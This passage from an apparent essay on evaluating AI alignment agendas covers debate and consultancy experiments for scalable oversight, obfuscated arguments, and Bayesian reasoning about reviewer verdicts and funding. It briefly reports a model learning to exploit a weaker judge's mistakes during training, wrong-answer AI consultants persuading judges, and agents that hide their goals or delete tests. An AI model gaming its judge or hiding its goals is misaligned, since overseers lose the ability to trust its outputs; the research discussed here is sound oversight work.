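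Technical terms can have the same effect, as made-up jargon did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. The goal-reading team can check for this by deleting phrases such as "sparse features in the residual stream" from its document. If what remains is "agents keep a record of their goals because their goals are recorded inside them", the original document contained no explanation.

### Hearing only one side

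The people who answer an outsider's questions about their agenda know more about it than the outsider does, and they hope to be convincing. AI researchers have studied a similar situation, because people may have to judge answers from language models that know more than they do. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers usually compare such a debate with a *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy's judge. An outsider who hears only from the goal-reading team is in that position too.

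In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges couldn't see. The AI systems had the full text and could quote from it, and a program checked the quotations. Each question had two possible answers, and consultants argued for the wrong one half the time. The table shows how often judges chose correctly.

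| Help the judge received | Language models as judges | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two AIs debating | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince the judge. Model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. Asking questions didn't make human judges more accurate in debates. In consultancies, their most common mistake was failing to get the key quotations from an AI arguing for the wrong answer. An outsider should therefore ask the team directly for its failed experiments instead of relying on clever questions to uncover them.

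Most researchers believe what they argue, so a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an unfair model of them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the consultant, the consultant's choice was right 84 percent of the time. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

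Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of the consultant's answers, whether they are right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 756 of the 840 right ones and 144 of the 160 wrong ones. Right answers make up 84 percent of those accepted, the same share as before, so the judge's approval doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but did slightly worse when the first debater was right.

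Kenton and colleagues tested nine kinds of task, including mathematics and logic, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Compared with no help at all, debate made most judges more accurate when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see. On text questions where everyone had the same information, it helped one moderately weak judge, made no significant difference to another and made the weakest judge less accurate. Judges can also miss a flaw that a debater points out. In 11 of 12 mistaken verdicts on logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

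### What newer debate experiments found

A critic helps only if the judge uses what the critic knows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge decide if a stronger model has solved a programming or logic problem correctly. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first written critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models.

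In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and language models on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the people in each condition to start with a false belief about the subject. They did not give false beliefs to the models in the table.

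| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one AI | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one AI | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

People who heard a debate improved by a statistically significant amount, but 42 percent of individuals still chose wrongly afterwards. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 percent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy. When the judges were copies of a single language model, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while those on panels of different models did the opposite. A team with several outsiders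 should collect their written verdicts before they talk to one another.

Authors can also mislead readers unintentionally by revising a document until people approve of it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model would accept. After a while, the solutions became less accurate even as the judge's approval kept rising, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent when a program checked the answers, and with the critic it stayed near its peak as training continued. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer.

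If the goal-reading team rewrites its document after every sceptical reading, the tenth version may be much more persuasive than the first without any better evidence. The team can guard against this by reserving some outsiders who haven't seen earlier drafts and giving them a one-page critique by the sceptic from the adversarial collaboration. These outsiders should then check at least one of the sceptic's claims against the data.

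The reading experiments probably make this look easier than it is. Their judges could rely on quotations checked against the text, and Khan and colleagues warn that without them, an AI arguing for a wrong answer could invent a story to support it. A team can show its data on today's agents, but neither the team nor the sceptic has any text to quote about agents that don't exist yet.

### Flaws that nobody can find

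In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Even a competent critic may be unable to find the error in such an argument, despite knowing that the conclusion is false and that an error must exist.

Suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The second debater knows it isn't, because a fast test can show that a number has divisors without revealing what they are. The judge doesn't understand the test, so the first debater offers a simpler argument by splitting the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none of them contains an actual divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but neither debater knows which. When the judge asks the second debater to point to the error, he can't, so he seems to have no real objection.

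The same thing could happen with an alignment agenda. A team might split the claim that its method will work on future agents into 200 small claims that each sound reasonable. An outsider may restate the argument perfectly, suspect that it is wrong and still be unable to say where. Asking the outsider for a specific objection is normally sensible, but here it would favour the team.

In later theoretical work, the critic can express doubt without locating the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025, and Elasky and colleagues say it aims to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 0.1 percent chance of containing the divisor. The 1,000 chances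 add up to 100 percent, so the estimator can maintain that the number isn't prime without saying where the divisor is. To win, the prover has to challenge one of these probabilities, and can't do so reliably without knowing where the divisor is.

The method's guarantee needs arguments whose conclusions don't change when the small probabilities change slightly. Many long arguments fail this condition. If an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 90 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it falls to about 37 percent. Nobody can judge by intuition whether a claim about future AI has a 99.99 or a 99.9 percent chance of being right.

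A team can reduce the problem by keeping its premises few and large, and by accepting an outsider's estimate for the whole argument as well as for each step. The outsider can also apply the argument to a case with a known answer. Suppose researchers once expected another method of reading goals to work on larger models, but it failed. If the team's 200 claims sound just as reasonable when the old method's name replaces the new one, the argument is unreliable, even if nobody can say which claim is false.

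### Changing the concepts to suit the reader

Outsiders can also approve an agenda because its proponents have translated it into ideas they already hold. In the 2021 debates, Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky to show that his concepts were precise. In February 2026, Ngo argued in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the alignment community had paid too much attention to the concepts of mainstream machine learning.

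Ngo writes that machine-learning researchers used to think designers gave an AI its goals by choosing a reward function, which scores its behaviour. In that picture, it made little sense to instruct an AI in ordinary English, or to talk about its *situational awareness*, meaning its knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Alignment researchers already used both ideas, which turned out to fit language models well. Until then, explaining such concepts to machine-learning researchers was "laborious and unrewarding". Even those who accepted a concept in principle seldom followed up its consequences, partly, Ngo thinks, because doing so would have affected their identities and career plans.

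Ngo also thinks that translation sometimes damaged the ideas, and his main example is "goal misgeneralisation". An agent learns to play a game in which a coin always lies at the far right of the level. When somebody moves the coin, the agent still runs to the right. Calling this misgeneralisation suggests that the agent should have learned to want the coin, but its training fitted wanting the coin and running right equally well. In his view, the deeper problem is that "correct generalisation" isn't a well-defined concept, and the new name hides this.

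Ngo includes his own work in the criticism. His paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* was mainly meant to make alignment concepts understandable to machine-learning researchers, and he now thinks it much less valuable than he once did. He also thinks Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, made a significant mistake by pushing so hard for this kind of engagement. He concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better grounded in the existing literature. He is less sure that the criticism applies to "out-of-context reasoning", a model's use of facts it learned in training that don't appear in its prompt, because putting that idea in machine-learning terms seems to have led to interesting experiments.

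The readers who replied mostly did not dispute the claim about wasted effort. One recalled that OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers, was meant to let machine-learning researchers contribute to alignment. This reader agreed that it hadn't worked out. Most objections concerned Ngo's further claim that today's safety community relies on vague concepts such as "scheming", while people outside its mainstream develop better ones, for instance by understanding models in terms of personas. One reader called the persona work "unfalsifiable just so stories". Another said that researchers already draw finer distinctions about scheming than Ngo acknowledges, and that they shouldn't have to settle what "alignment" means before using a working concept.

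Ngo's case for ignoring machine-learning researchers is weaker than his case against changing a concept to please them. He names concepts that later proved useful, but doesn't count those that machine-learning researchers rightly ignored. He also doesn't compare what alignment researchers achieved with what they would have achieved if they had kept to themselves.

Goal reading shows how a translation can produce a false pass. Suppose a reviewer suggests replacing "the record of the agent's goal" with "a pattern that predicts the agent's reward". The new phrase is familiar and easy to measure, and every reviewer accepts it. But an agent may predict what its trainers will reward while pursuing something else, which is the case that worries the team. The reviewers have therefore approved a different premise from the one the agenda depends on, which remains untested.

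The team could catch this by applying both phrases to the same ten cases, as it did when checking whether its members agreed about the word "goal". If the answers differ, the phrases don't mean the same thing.

Ngo's argument affects which outsiders a team should ask, and when. While a concept is still taking shape, the team might start with a philosopher or mathematician who is willing to learn its terms. Machine-learning researchers should see the concept once the team can say what it would observe if the concept applied. Their demand for precision helps most then, because they can ask for a better measurement without having to replace the idea.

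### Choosing problems that are easy to see

An agenda can also pass because it addresses a problem everyone recognises, whether or not solving that problem would make AI safer overall. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains open. One example is AI helping people build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may deploy an AI without noticing that the problem is unsolved.

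Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so companies deploy powerful AI sooner. That leaves less time for the obscure problems, so the work may have little value or even do harm. Dai considers making an obscure problem legible "almost as good as solving it".

An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Leaders understand problem A but not problem B. The chance that someone has solved B rises by 10 percentage points a year. Researchers will solve A in six years, or in three if more people join them.

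| | Leaders wait until A is solved | Leaders deploy after five years regardless |
|---|---|---|
| A takes six years | Both solved: 60% | Both solved: 0%, because A is still open |
| A takes three years | Both solved: 30% | Both solved: 50% |

The extra people halve the chance that both problems are solved before deployment if leaders wait, but raise it from zero to 50 percent if leaders don't.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai replied that his argument still applies to safety problems that are likely to delay deployment. This limit makes the argument more defensible but narrower, since it no longer counts against work on problems that companies understand and ignore.

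Other readers argued that problems become easier to solve as they become more visible. Researchers can experiment on a failure once they can produce it in a model, so that may be the wrong time to stop working on it. One reader applied this to Joseph Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had made Dai uneasy. If Carlsmith didn't work on the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, the reader said, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. Dai summarised an argument from Paul Christiano that solving a legible problem can be a necessary step towards solving an obscure one. Dai would ask how strong that dependence is, and whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

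Perhaps the most troubling reply was that legibility may be a good guide to importance. If so, many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to fruitless ones. A reader who shared Dai's worry about legible problems thought the greater danger was that solving them often makes obscure problems worse. The reader's main example was training on human feedback. The mathematical experiment with the weaker judge illustrates how training for approval can remove the mistakes a judge notices while increasing those the judge misses.

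Acceptance of an agenda's first answer shows that the problem is real, but not that the agenda should work on it. A funder who ranks agendas by how readily outsiders see the problem will favour those that companies already have reasons to solve. Outsiders should therefore also say who else would solve the problem if this team didn't, and whether anyone would delay deploying an AI because of it. Goal reading's example of an agent deleting tests is easy to understand, and customers will complain about it, so AI companies may deal with it anyway. The harder question is whether the readings will still work on agents that have learned to hide their goals, and customers may not complain about that until it is too late.

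Dai's argument is a reason not to drop a problem when the first attempt to explain it fails. It is compatible with explaining problems to outsiders. He wants researchers to make obscure problems understandable, and a puzzled outsider can show them which part of the explanation needs work.

### When failure becomes an excuse

A team could use either view to defend a worthless agenda, answering every critic by saying that the critic is trapped in the wrong ontology or that important problems are always hard to see. MIRI's 2016 warning that reviewers wouldn't be impressed had the same weakness.

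Ngo and Dai don't claim such an exemption. Ngo criticises concepts that are popular in his own community, and Dai published a list of problems he had tried to make legible over the years. He says some have become easier for other people to see, while some remain obscure to many important groups. But a team that borrows their arguments should offer something in place of the approval it lacks.

Someone who takes Ngo's view could offer a record of predictions. They would list the main concepts alignment researchers used in, say, 2016, including the ones that led nowhere, and ask a person with no stake in the result to score how well each described later models. Situational awareness would probably do well. For a concept too new to have such a record, they could set a date by which machine-learning reviewers will assess it and make a prediction that differs from what the reviewers' own concepts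 imply. A team can't postpone this review indefinitely by citing Ngo's comparison of early alignment ideas to butterflies that too much handling would harm.

Someone who takes Dai's view could name the obscure problem, describe how it would cause harm and say when ordinary observers should start to see signs of it. They could also find at least a few outsiders who come to understand it given enough time, even if company leaders don't. Dai's original post gave no examples of illegible problems because he expected most readers to misunderstand or dismiss them. One reader replied that it was better to be dismissed after giving examples than without giving any. Examples also let people check years later how many of the problems turned out to be real.

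## How far a result should move a judgement

Sound agendas sometimes fail the test and unsound ones sometimes pass, so how much a result should change a judgement depends on how often each kind of agenda produces it. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20 percent chance of being sound before any outsider has looked at it. The table uses invented figures to show how outsiders might respond to 1,000 such agendas.

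| Result | Sound agendas (200) | Unsound agendas (800) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being sound after this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | 90 (45%) | 400 (50%) | 0.9 | 18% |
| Reasoned rejection | 40 (20%) | 320 (40%) | 0.5 | 11% |
| Acceptance | 70 (35%) | 80 (10%) | 3.5 | 47% |

Outsiders accept 150 agendas, of which 70 (47 percent) are sound. An accepted agenda is still slightly more likely to be unsound than sound, because there were four times as many unsound agendas as sound ones to begin with.

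The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the agenda is sound than if it is unsound. With it, Bayes's rule gives the same answers without any counting:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 20 percent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An acceptance multiplies the odds by 3.5, which raises them to 0.875. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it becomes 0.875 / 1.875, or about 47 percent.

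Two funders can agree on how strong a review is as evidence and still disagree about the agenda. After the same acceptance, a funder who started at 5 percent would end at 16 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would end at 78 percent. Both shifts correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, which is weak evidence by medical standards. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives rough guidelines in which a ratio between 2 and 5 indicates a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and a ratio above 10 indicates a large one.

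### Why incomprehension counts for little

When outsiders can't understand an agenda's foundational answers, the funder's estimate of whether the agenda is sound barely changes, because sound and unsound agendas confuse people about equally often. A sound agenda may confuse them because its concepts are new, and an unsound one because it has no clear idea to understand.

Those figures depend on how much help the outsiders had. If they read the document alone for an hour, perhaps 80 percent would fail to understand it whether or not the agenda was sound, so a failure would not change the judgement. If they worked with the team for six months, perhaps 10 percent would still fail to understand a sound agenda, and 40 percent an unsound one. The ratio would then be 0.25, and a failure would lower the chance that the agenda is sound from 20 to 6 percent.

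Confusion could count in an agenda's favour. If sound agendas confused 60 percent of outsiders and unsound ones 50 percent, an outsider's confusion would raise the chance that the agenda is sound to 23 percent. Anyone who treats confusion as a sign of depth is assuming, roughly, that sound agendas confuse people more often than unsound ones do. The history of science can't support that assumption until somebody counts the wrong theories that confused experts as well as the right ones.

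The funder may be able to check the argument behind a reasoned rejection. Suppose a reviewer shows that altering the supposed goal record seldom changes an agent's plans, and the funder lowers the second premise of goal reading from 0.7 to 0.2. The product of the five premises falls from 0.16 to about 0.05. The funder shouldn't also halve the odds because the reviewer rejected the agenda, since that would count the same evidence twice. The funder should use the likelihood ratio when they can't judge the objection and have to rely on the person who made it.

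### Searching for a favourable reviewer

The 47 percent figure applies if the funder chose one outsider in advance. If a team instead asks ten independent outsiders and reports only that at least one accepted, the chance of that result is 99 percent (1 − 0.65¹⁰) for a sound agenda and 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) for an unsound one. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, so the chance that the agenda is sound rises to 27 percent.

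If the team keeps asking outsiders until one accepts, however long that takes, an acceptance is certain and so is not evidence by itself. A funder who knows the order of the responses can still learn from them. The chance is 39 percent if the second outsider is the first to accept, but only 19 percent, about where it started, if the fifth is.

It also matters how the other reviewers responded. If one reviewer accepts the answer and nine don't understand it, the chance stays at 25 percent. If those nine instead reject it independently and give reasons, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. A team that reports "one of our ten reviewers was convinced" could be describing either case.

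Lawyers face the same temptation when they hire expert witnesses. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, imagines a test that misses contaminated soil a quarter of the time. If the soil is contaminated, a defendant who hires three experts to run the test has a 58 percent chance of getting at least one result that wrongly clears it. With ten experts, the chance is 94 percent. The judge Richard Posner suggested making lawyers name every expert they had approached.

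A lawyer can get around this rule by choosing a favourable expert the first time. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, points out that lawyers can often predict an expert's opinion from previous cases. He proposes that an intermediary choose a competent expert without bias, for example at random from a list, and not reveal which side is asking. A side that used a favourable opinion obtained this way would have to disclose any others it had obtained through the same process. A funder could arrange reviews of an alignment agenda in much the same way. Reviewers would usually recognise whose agenda it was, but they needn't know whether its authors, a rival or a funder had commissioned the review.

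These calculations apply to the favourable review of logical induction that helped persuade Open Philanthropy in 2017. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked before finding this reviewer, how many of them were qualified, or whether the others had understood the work. It also did not say whether it chose this reviewer at random or because somebody expected them to like the paper. With the invented figures, one acceptance could mean 47 percent, 27 percent or much less, depending on these details.

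The earlier reviews shouldn't all count as failed attempts, because most were of other papers. The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the funder as more favourable than before about MIRI's technical output. The ratio could be high for that claim but near 1 for the agenda's answer about how it would help.

### Reviewers who think alike

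Several reviewers give more evidence than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Suppose n reviewers each give an agenda a score, their errors all have variance s², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. The variance of their average score is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent reviewers it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

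m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, since the number can never exceed 1/r, or 2 here. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 also count as about 1.8. A funder could therefore learn as much from one machine-learning researcher and one philosopher as from eight machine-learning researchers, if the correlations are anything like these and each reviewer is equally accurate. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example in which ten similar experts are as informative as two or three independent ones, which by the formula means a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

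The formula is for numerical scores, but it roughly applies to the three results. Eight independent reasoned rejections would lower the chance that the agenda is sound from 20 percent to 0.1 percent. If the eight count as only 1.8 independent rejections, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

Reviewers may agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake. The correlation in the formula is between their errors, and nobody can measure it directly until the truth about the agenda is known, but the reasons they give offer a clue. Eight reviewers who independently find eight different faults are unlikely to all be wrong. If they all repeat one objection, the funder should check it with particular care. Mathematicians dismissed Heegner's proof for years because of a single false claim about it.

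### When authors expect a poor reception

MIRI warned in 2016 that reviewers would probably be unimpressed either way, which implies a likelihood ratio close to 1 for an unimpressed review. The warning doesn't settle how much an impressed review should count. In the table, the funder again starts at 20 percent, and the chances of impressing a reviewer are invented.

| Chance of impressing a reviewer, if sound / if unsound | After an unimpressed reviewer | After an impressed reviewer |
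|---|---|---|
| 10% / 8% | 20% | 24% |
| 10% / 1% | 19% | 71% |
| 60% / 10%, after 40 hours with the authors | 10% | 60% |

An unimpressed reviewer barely changes the funder's judgement in the first two rows. An impressed reviewer is strong evidence in the second row but not in the first, because unsound work impresses reviewers less often in the second. The third row is the only one in which the funder would learn a good deal from either result.

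The funder doesn't have to accept the authors' forecast. Authors know how hard their work is to follow, but they also benefit if a bad review doesn't count. If a funder thinks an agenda has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and that a sound agenda would impress 30 percent of reviewers and an unsound one 5 percent, an unimpressed review should lower its estimate to about 16 percent.

When Beckstead asked for forecasts in 2016, Soares gave a single probability for each response, such as a 20 percent chance that an adviser would rate *Inductive Coherence* as good for reducing the risk from AI. A likelihood ratio needs two probabilities for each response, one if the agenda is sound and one if it isn't. Authors may struggle to imagine that their agenda is unsound, so a sceptic can supply the second probability.

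Soares also expected the advisers' ratings of the theorem-proving paper's importance to rise "a bit, but not a ton" after an afternoon's conversation. A team could make a similar prediction and test it. It would predict how many outsiders will accept its answers after 40 hours, and what a separate group of outsiders would say about an agenda the team considers unsound. If the team can't name any test on which sound and unsound agendas would get different results, more reviews won't help, and the funder has to rely on its starting estimate.

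### Deciding what to do

A result is useful to a funder only if it could change what the funder does. Suppose fully funding goal reading costs $2 million, and the agenda, if sound, is worth $20 million to the funder after allowing for the chance that the team never finishes. Funding is then worthwhile if the chance that the agenda is sound exceeds 2/20, or 10 percent. If the funder starts at 20 percent, their estimate would stay above 10 percent after any of the three results from a single outsider. If the only choices are full funding and nothing, one review can't change the decision and isn't worth commissioning.

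A small trial gives the funder a third choice. Suppose it costs $200,000, and that sound agendas pass 85 percent of the time and unsound ones 15 percent. The funder pays for the full programme only after a pass. If p is the chance that the agenda is sound, the expected gains in millions of dollars are:

- Fund in full now: 20p − 2
- Run the trial first: 17p − 2 × (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)) − 0.2, which simplifies to 15.6p − 0.5

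The trial is the best choice when p is between about 3.2 and 34 percent. Below that range the funder should stop, and above it the funder should pay for the whole programme.

| What outsiders concluded | Chance of being sound | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The one outsider chosen in advance accepted | 47% | Fund in full |
| At least one of ten accepted | 27% | Trial |
| One could not follow it | 18% | Trial |
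| One gave a reasoned rejection | 11% | Trial |
| Three gave reasoned rejections, with correlation 0.5 | 8% | Trial |
| Three gave independent reasoned rejections | 3.0% | Stop |

An undisclosed search for reviewers could therefore cost this funder $2 million, because evidence that justifies only a trial could appear to justify full funding.

These limits depend on how good the trial is. If it covers only today's agents, more unsound agendas might pass. If 40 percent of unsound agendas passed, a trial would be the best choice only between about 6 and 26 percent. Any delay to the full programme also makes a trial less attractive.

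If outsiders can't follow the argument, the team should revise the explanation before running a trial, because revising costs much less. If they get lost at the same step, the team should rewrite that step and show it to new people. The funder should lower its estimate, and not pay for another draft, if outsiders still can't follow the argument after months of help.

A funder should replace reviewers if they lacked the skill or the time, or if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. But it should do this only if it would also have replaced them after a favourable verdict, and it should keep their verdicts on record. Otherwise, replacing reviewers becomes another way to search for a favourable verdict.

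An agenda that will probably fail can still deserve money. *Hits-Based Giving*, an essay by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), treats a grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to one that will certainly prevent 500. In an earlier version, the funder said it was open to work more than 90 percent likely to fail. It also worried that favouring ideas easy to explain to outsiders would steer it away from neglected ones, though it thought it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with its view.

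One outsider's confusion is only weak evidence against an agenda. But if ten outsiders assess it independently and none accepts it, the chance that it is sound falls from 20 percent to 1 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to about 12 percent, which could still justify a trial.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a large enough payoff can justify almost any agenda. If the funder in the example valued a sound agenda at $2 billion, it would pay for the full programme at any chance above 0.1 percent, and few reviews could change its mind. The decision would depend almost entirely on the $2 billion, so outsiders should examine that figure too. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it doesn't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like.

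A funder with limited money also has to compare agendas. In 2016, Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. An 11 percent chance may justify funding goal reading if nothing better is available, but not if another agenda with the same cost and payoff has a 15 percent chance and there is money for only one.
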